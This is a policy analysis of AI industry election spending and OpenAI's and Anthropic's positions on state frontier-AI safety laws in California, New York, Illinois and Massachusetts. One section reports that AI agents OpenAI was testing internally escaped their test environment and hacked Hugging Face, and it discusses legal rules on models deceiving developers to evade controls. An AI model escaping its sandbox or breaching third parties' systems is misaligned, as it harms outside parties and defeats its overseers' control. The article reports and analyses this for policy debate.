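By the primary, Bores was the only candidate the network had opposed. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* compared the tactic to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and other politicians had reason to think that opposing the cryptocurrency industry was dangerous. On this interpretation, Leading the Future opposed Bores more to deter other legislators from copying the RAISE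 Act than to influence who held one Manhattan seat.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was an equally obvious target because he was also running for Congress, in San Francisco. By late June the network had opposed only Bores, so it hadn't spent against Wiener before California's primary three weeks earlier. It could still have supported one of his rivals, and other donors with an interest in AI could have spent for or against him.

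Bores attracted far more help from AI safety groups than Leading the Future spent against him.

| Spender | Main source of money | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | Elect Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
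| Michael Bloomberg | His own fortune | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The figure for Think Big comes from FEC records in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and the other figures come from Transformer's report on the result. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, backed Bores's main opponent, and his money made the two sides' funds roughly equal. Among the AI groups alone, Bores's side had more than twice as much to spend.

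Lasher beat Bores by 39 percent to 35 percent, with most ballots counted. He had been the favorite throughout. He had once been Hochul's policy director, and both she and Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, had endorsed him. Bores's odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent in November, when Leading the Future joined the race, to 31 percent the day before the vote. Polls also suggest that Bores was gaining ground, from nine points behind in April to nearly tied in May. The attacks brought him national press coverage and sympathetic donors, so they may have helped him as much as they hurt him. The money spent for him could also explain his rise, although much of it came late.

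Leading the Future's advertisements said very little about its position on AI law and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and taken donations from its employees. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement, and named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the company, among Leading the Future's donors. The super PAC's donors evidently didn't share that objection to Palantir but were choosing an attack that would work on Manhattan Democrats.

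The industry also gained less from Lasher's victory than the result suggests. In his victory speech he said he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", meaning the two AI companies he saw behind the spending. He had promised to support a national halt to building data centers and limits on government use of AI for surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that he had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. That seems too strong, since Bores had campaigned on independent safety testing and a possible "kill switch" for AI, and Transformer listed neither among Lasher's commitments. Still, the super PAC had spent over $8 million to defeat Bores, and the winner also wanted to regulate AI. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that Bores's supporters had failed too, because they had wanted to boast of electing "a vocal AI regulation champion".

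### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress had founded to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic wrote that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations opposed to AI safeguards and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". It said the nonprofit would work with politicians who supported transparency for frontier developers and export controls on AI chips, and who opposed federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Leading the Future had campaigned for nearly the opposite position on preemption the year before.

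Most reporters assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift would help elect candidates. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that Public First Action was already launching advertisements for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. An affiliated super PAC, Defending Our Values, was supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

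In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. It disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* argued that the earlier silence had probably helped Public First Action, which looked like a match for Leading the Future without revealing how much it could spend on campaigns. Anthropic had not said anything false in February, but for two months it did not correct a widespread misunderstanding that helped its allies.

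On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million and described the restriction more fully. It said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. The money had to go to public education and policy work.

Education can be hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. A politician facing an election would welcome such an advertisement, but the tax authorities may not count it as campaigning because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

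Anthropic's restricted money can also let Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on campaigns. Political nonprofits like it may support or oppose candidates, but campaigning cannot be their primary activity, which is usually interpreted to mean that it must be less than half of their spending. If the group spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns and stay within that limit. It did have other donors, since it claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had by then announced only the first $20 million. It is unclear whether the group used its restricted money this way, and it didn't answer when Transformer asked how much of its funding was available for elections.

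It is therefore misleading to say that Anthropic spent $13 million on Bores. The money was spent by Jobs and Democracy PAC, which belongs to the same network as Public First Action. Several news outlets described the PAC as partly or indirectly funded by Anthropic. If Public First Action respected the restriction, none of Anthropic's money reached the PAC, though the company did strengthen the network that supported Bores.

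People who work at Anthropic faced no such restriction. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). He and five employees together gave over $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In April, Anthropic registered a committee, AnthroPAC, to pool voluntary employee gifts of up to $5,000 a year each. AnthroPAC would give to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

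If Amodei's $1 million is evidence of Anthropic's position, then Brockman's $25 million is evidence of OpenAI's. Amodei's giving matched Anthropic's public statements, but Brockman was financing a group that wanted to override state laws, some of which OpenAI was praising by mid-2026.

### Winning elections and changing votes

Leading the Future and Public First both largely stayed out of the November 2026 general elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that each had supported winning candidates in the primaries. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to protect Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina from a challenger on her left. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida.

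In the final weeks, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, keep her seat. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had been the model for the campaign against Bores, returned to the Senate after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers. Any politicians who had concluded from 2024 that they would lose elections if they opposed a rich technology industry now had less reason to believe it, though national swings decided many of these races.

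Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. He also has business interests in cars and rockets there, so the spending is not reliable evidence of xAI's position on frontier AI laws.

Chris Larsen invested in Anthropic and paid for the $3.3 million campaign to elect Bores. In October he told KQED that California should stop building data centers until it had more AI regulation. Yet he was a main funder of Grow California, a committee that spent $24 million on moderate Democrats for the state legislature. It spent millions against Jackie Elward, a progressive who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". Larsen had said that Grow California was meant to counter organized labor's influence, which would explain why it opposed a candidate who agreed with him about data centers. Elward was ahead in the count a week after the election. David McCuan, a political scientist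 at Sonoma State University, thought the spending had backfired by making her better known.

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's state races, and at least nine Democrats with business backing won. Eight of them had never served in the legislature. KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) quoted reporter Kate Wolffe as saying that nobody knew how they would vote, though their records suggested sympathy for lighter AI regulation. A few had promised to put guardrails on AI.

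Some legislators may owe their seats to this money, but they also have to please their districts. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, told the Los Angeles Times, "One billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes." A donor can also get what it wants by helping candidates who already agree with it. A winner's later vote for a weaker bill would then look like the result of the donation, even if the donation hadn't changed the winner's views.

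Direct lobbying reveals more about what its sponsors want than election spending does, because lobbyists ask officials for specific changes to bills. It can also cost much less. By October 2025, the American Innovators Network had committed at least $350,000 to its lobbying and advertising campaign in Albany against the RAISE Act and other bills. Think Big spent over 20 times that to keep Bores out of Congress.

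## OpenAI and Anthropic on stricter state laws in 2026

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both welcomed the frontier AI laws in California and New York. OpenAI wanted other large states to pass matching laws, while Anthropic wanted each new law to require more of developers than the last.

### Matching laws or rising standards

OpenAI calls its approach reverse federalism. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Chris Lehane said in May 2026 that the idea was for big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was deadlocked. He expected California, New York and Illinois to regulate anyway, so OpenAI could only influence what kind of rules they chose.

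Lehane took the method from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because they didn't let people sue over violations. Lehane said that this time OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, partly because government oversight would give the public more confidence in AI.

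In July, Lehane wrote that the matching laws should require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that further additions would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork that was hard to enforce and took money away from safety. He also wrote that states should stay out of highly technical reviews because federal experts had more resources and access to classified systems. Jason Kwon had used much the same argument in 2024 to oppose California regulating catastrophic risk at all, while Lehane used it only to limit what states did about that risk.

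Lehane's list includes audits, which neither California nor New York requires. The audit requirement comes from Illinois, where OpenAI had endorsed an audit bill two months earlier. OpenAI's common standard can therefore become stricter over time, and OpenAI's position on a new bill depends on whether it accepts the requirements the bill adds.

Anthropic thinks state standards for AI have to keep rising. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED in the summer of 2026 that the transparency laws of 2025 were "a really important start". But AI systems were advancing quickly, and he said transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed. SB 53 gave no regulator that power, so new state laws are the main way left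 to update the rules.

Anthropic wants the federal government, but not the states, to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though Fernandez called this an evolving conversation. Anthropic had already seen how the federal government might use such a power when it took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone after receiving an export control directive from the Trump administration. It later wrote that blocking a model should require a fair and transparent evaluation.

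Both strategies start from the idea that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus across bills in five states. Beyond that, each company is worried about a real problem. Developers could end up with dozens of overlapping reviews if every state adds its own duty. If every state instead copies a text from 2025, they may all have the same gap, which legislators will have to close one state at a time.

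### The liability shield in Illinois

The first test was in Illinois, where OpenAI began by backing SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026. It would have protected frontier model developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or property damage of $1 billion or more. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection covered cases where a model helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

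To qualify for the liability shield, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely negligent could still qualify. For example, if a developer's careless testing missed an obvious way to get instructions for a pathogen out of its model, but the developer had not knowingly ignored the danger, victims of a resulting attack could not have held it liable. Because the shield covered only harms above the bill's thresholds, a developer could have been liable for negligently causing ten deaths but protected if its negligence had caused a thousand.

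OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for OpenAI, warned against inconsistent state requirements. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping legislation. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Challenges OpenAI-Backed Illinois Bill to Limit AI Liability*, a developer could also have complied by adopting EU safety requirements. Lehane had asked California for something similar in August 2025.

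These reasons explain why OpenAI would like the EU clause, but they don't explain the liability shield, since states can have identical safety rules and still let victims sue.

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April. Fernandez said that good transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, since the bill made exceptions for intentional and reckless conduct, but his main point was right. It was also consistent with Anthropic's 2024 request that courts consider the quality of a developer's framework after a catastrophe. Under SB 3444, a careless developer would have needed only to publish its reports to avoid liability.

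### Annual audits in Illinois

The two companies soon both supported an Illinois bill, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315. Announced on 13 May, it repeated the main duties in the California and New York laws for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and added a yearly independent third-party audit. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* described Anthropic as backing a competing bill that month. But Anthropic joined OpenAI in testifying for SB 315, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. The House passed it unanimously the following week.

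Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explained that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety policies. A developer with a lenient framework can therefore pass the audit by following it. A news report reposted on SoylentNews made the audits sound tougher than they are by describing them as independent safety testing of frontier models. The audits will still add a check from outside the company, whereas in California the public mostly has to rely on what the developer reports about itself.

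OpenAI supported the bill as a step towards a national standard focused on the most capable models. Fernandez told NBC News that leading developers already did most of this voluntarily and that the law would set a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet".

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was pleasantly surprised. He told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws and leave out the audits. He thought OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had been "extremely reactive and haphazard" and that its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so his reaction is decent evidence that the company had accepted something it might previously have resisted.

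The American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against the RAISE Act, opposed the audits. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an expensive requirement for startups with few or no lawyers. Such startups are unlikely to have the $500 million in revenue that would make the audits apply to them. Kudon and others had a stronger objection that Illinois was departing from the common standard companies said they wanted. OpenAI had asked states to match one another's laws, but it endorsed the Illinois law even though it differed slightly from the others.

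Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". This is a reasonable worry, since hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer under a state law. The auditors' inexperience may matter less when they check whether a company followed its own plan than when they judge whether a model is dangerous.

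Governor JB Pritzker had said he would sign SB 315, and in October 2026 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* listed Illinois as one of the three states with enacted frontier AI laws. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Violations can bring civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue under it.

### Evaluations every four months in Massachusetts

The agreement lasted about two months. On 23 July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a large economic development bill that covered catastrophic risk from AI as well as housing, research funding and electric scooters. Senator Barry Finegold, who guided the bill through the Senate, said it would keep the state competitive while holding AI companies accountable, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026).

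The AI provisions included a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois. They also required leading developers to have their models independently evaluated for catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, called this evaluation requirement a first for a US state. The evaluators would not have to rely on the developer's guidelines, and the public would see their findings.

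| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check on whether the developer follows its framework | Yearly | Yearly |
| Outside evaluation of how dangerous its models are | Not required | At least every 120 days |
| OpenAI | Supported | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Its trade group, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill | Opposed |

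The positions on the Massachusetts bill come from The Information's reporting, as summarized in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Fernandez wrote that it raised safety standards while allowing innovation to continue.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, wanted Massachusetts to follow the Illinois law instead. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks the legislators feared.

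OpenAI's warning about delay is plausible but needed more explanation. Massachusetts could not have used the findings to halt AI development, so a developer would not have needed a good result before releasing a model. Frequent evaluations might still take engineers away from preparing a release, or make a company reluctant to launch a model just before an unfavorable report came out.

Fowler's comparison with an engine made the proposal sound further from OpenAI's existing duties than it was. OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU Code of Practice, which generally requires updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The proposal's four-month interval is only somewhat shorter. The larger change is that outsiders, rather than the developer, would write the assessment, and the public would read it. A company could reasonably worry that evaluators would publish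 mistakes. Lehane's argument that states lack technical expertise applies only in part, because private organizations would have done the assessments, though they might still have lacked access to classified information about weapons.

The proposal also had a weakness that neither company emphasized. Developers would hire the evaluators themselves, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. An evaluator that wanted to be rehired four months later would therefore have some reason to be lenient.

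The bill's outcome is unclear. In August, the Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the AI provisions, which Healey had not included in her own economic proposal. On 2 October, Finegold was still arguing for state safeguards at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported that he thought regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. AEI's list of states with frontier laws did not include Massachusetts later that month, so the proposal had probably not become law by then.

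### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI asked for stricter rules in California while it was opposing them in Massachusetts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state had concluded the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. The breach also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The closest match was the rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that rule applies only when the deception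 clearly shows an increased risk of catastrophe, and a break-in at one company doesn't necessarily show that.

Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake by choosing a narrower bill over SB 1047. SB 1047 might well have covered the breach, because it required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Someone would still have had to decide whether the breach had raised that risk. New York's law probably has the same gap as California's, because Hochul replaced a rule similar to SB 1047's with a definition copied largely from SB 53.

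In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal security controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post.

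The request would change the law's focus. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but much of it concerns what they disclose when they release a model. OpenAI argued that a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. Calvin had some complaints about other parts but welcomed this one. He wrote that the idea was still new to policymakers and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI.

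OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it might exclude a model that damaged a third party's systems without exposing confidential information. In the quoted wording, OpenAI also asks only for monitoring. A developer could detect a similar breach and have no duty to tell the state unless legislators also changed the reporting rules. OpenAI may have assumed that reporting would follow, but it could easily have asked for it.

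OpenAI also left very little time. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the post, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Legislators can draft, print and pass an amendment in ten days, but it is difficult, and OpenAI's request appears to have come too late for 2026. The company could hardly have asked before the breach, but it could have asked a few weeks sooner. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

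### The replies to OpenAI

Press accounts treated the request as a reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to SB 53. Anthropic had suggested improvements earlier, while endorsing the bill and before it became law. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53 in 2025, but it asked Newsom that year for an exemption that would have left the bill with little force.

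Calvin found OpenAI's statement of support for the law "a little funny" given the company's behavior while legislators were debating it. He was also tired of hearing about reverse federalism, which he said seemed "kinda like normal federalism to me". He had a point about the name, since American states have long passed laws before Congress did. OpenAI's version is distinctive because the company asks later states to copy the earlier ones closely, while Calvin would prefer to let them go further.

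Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while "fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had pushed to overturn most state AI laws.

Others suspected that OpenAI would profit from the change. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that monitoring staff and technology would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford, which could create a regulatory "moat" around OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It now said that its new safeguards had required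 substantial engineering work and delayed its research, which gives it a reason to want its rivals to adopt them too.

How far this would act as a moat depends on who has to comply. If legislators added the duties to those that apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most startups would be exempt. If the duties covered every frontier developer, Kimura's warning would apply to well-funded newcomers such as Safe Superintelligence. The LinkedIn wording does not make clear which developers would be covered. In *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, Nair (2026) also accused OpenAI of building a moat, citing its wish that federal rules exempt startups and open-weight models. That example undercuts the accusation, because an exemption would spare OpenAI's smaller competitors the cost of compliance.

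Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested another cynical reading: OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. Kimura himself thought the request could give OpenAI an advantage and still be a sensible response to more capable models. This seems right, because OpenAI's models had just exposed a gap in the law, whatever the company hoped to gain.

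### SB 813, AB 1405 and the 2027 session

OpenAI backed two more California bills in September 2026. SB 813 deals with independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors, which could help with Kovacevich's complaint that auditors are untested. According to Nair, OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, while they were awaiting Newsom's decision, along with a bill on child safety and another on biological threats. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day.

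The legislature had finished its work by 31 August, so by then OpenAI's endorsement could influence only the governor, and only for a few hours. The endorsement is fair evidence that OpenAI could accept the bills in their final form, but little evidence of what it wanted while legislators were writing them. It is unclear whether Anthropic endorsed either bill, or when.

Neither company's plans for SB 53 itself had become law by December. Wiener had predicted in February that third-party audits, which legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025, could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom's term ends in January 2027. It remained uncertain whether anyone would propose audits or OpenAI's monitoring rule in the 2027 session.

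In September, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state AI laws, and critics objected. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said Anthropic would revise the draft to make it clearer that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. Massachusetts had been trying to regulate in that area, with Anthropic's support.

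Dario Amodei took a firmer position on 30 November, in a proposal for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that he wanted federal law to set minimum requirements and let states pass stricter ones. He also wanted developers to remain liable under existing law for harm they caused, even if they followed every new rule.

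## Should states act before Congress does?

Every developer that has taken a clear position says it would prefer one national law on frontier AI to many state ones. But they disagree about what states should do until Congress passes such a law, and about which state laws the national one should override. These are separate issues, because a company could support California's law today and still want Congress to override it next year.

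A national law can override state laws in two main ways. It can set a floor, which lets states require more than the federal rules but not less, or a ceiling, which stops states from adding anything in the areas the law covers.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. LawAI, a legal research group, later wrote that the proposal would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Supporters of the moratorium were therefore asking states to wait with no assurance that Congress would act.

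OpenAI and Google had already asked for preemption in March 2025, when the White House invited ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on testing and security, and get relief from state rules in return. Google wanted federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws, especially on frontier AI. In May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman about a ten-year "learning period" without state regulation. Altman didn't quite endorse it, saying he wasn't sure what it meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach.

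The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a signed letter. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized banning state regulation, so the company's lobbying may not have reflected the views of all its senior staff. xAI does not seem to have taken a position. Musk attacked the budget bill, but mainly because of its cost.

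Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that Anthropic was lobbying on the other side, urging members of Congress to vote against the bill, which irritated White House officials. A few days later, Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly. He wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Anthropic was willing to let a federal transparency standard like this preempt state laws, but only after Congress had put it in place.

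The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Wiener announced his new version of SB 53 eight days later. California probably could not have enforced SB 53 under the House's version of the moratorium.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order he signed on 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The order did not repeal any state laws, so they stayed in force unless a court blocked them or legislators backed down.

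There is little public evidence of what the seven companies thought of Trump's order itself, but opponents of the plan used the companies' earlier statements against it. In a 26 November letter, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and friendly remarks by OpenAI and Meta as proof that leading companies thought California was moving in the right direction. This overstated OpenAI's support, since its quoted remark praised only the bill's path to alignment with federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, but this doesn't show whether they wanted the order to fail.

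The administration had more success with states whose laws were not yet in effect. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not pass the state Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. xAI is the only one of the seven companies known to have fought a state AI law in court alongside the administration, though that law did not address catastrophic risk.

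### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for in 2026

OpenAI's *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress set national duties first and preempt state law afterwards. The duties include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 9 September that the national rules had to be mandatory, but should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable models and not to startups. A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had proposed relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

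Lehane wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acts. This is nearly the opposite of what OpenAI told California in 2024, when it argued that the state should leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. Lehane was less clear about what should happen to state laws once Congress acts. He hoped Congress would "ultimately codify" the states' matching laws, and added that harmonization didn't mean freezing the requirements. But he never mentioned preemption or discussed whether a state could still go further than a federal law.

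Anthropic set out its conditions for preemption on 10 June. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, including independent safety tests of the most powerful models. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) identified the proposal as Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. In 2025, Amodei had been willing to let a federal transparency rule replace state laws, so Anthropic's conditions had become stricter.

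Anthropic's demands for a federal standard rose further between its September draft bill and Amodei's proposal of 30 November. It had been willing to accept a standard that states could not exceed, provided it was strict enough, but it came to ask for a minimum that states could exceed.

### A thousand bills and three laws

OpenAI cited roughly 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 as evidence of a growing patchwork. That number is about right, since the trade association CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But states had enacted only 131 of them, and most AI bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. By December 2026, only California, New York and Illinois appear to have enacted safety laws for frontier developers.

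Those three laws set the same thresholds for a catastrophe, and their main duties fall on developers above the same revenue level. The table shows how a large developer's duties differ from law to law, based mainly on a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
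| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Third-party audit | Not required, but developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Not required, but developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators | Required yearly |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. It would report incidents within 72 hours, hire an auditor for Illinois and protect whistleblowers everywhere. It would also have to register in New York and send reports to more than one agency. This is more work than complying with a single law, but no difference in the table forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's.

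At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave an example of a real conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a good argument for harmonizing laws on age verification, but it doesn't apply to the frontier safety laws.

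CCIA's chief economist also estimated that if Congress overrode state AI laws, the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off over the years to 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so very little of the total is compliance costs. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for judging what the three frontier laws cost a company like Google.

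It is reasonable to predict a patchwork of state frontier safety laws, but the laws now in force do not form much of one. Michigan legislators are considering a bill that would cover developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing in a year, regardless of revenue. According to CSIS, it would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal for evaluations every 120 days would add a larger burden. So far, though, the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while lighter ones that resemble what companies already do have become law.

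### What Congress had passed

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and no binding safety rules for frontier developers. States that had waited for Congress since OpenAI's letter of August 2024 would still have been waiting more than two years later.

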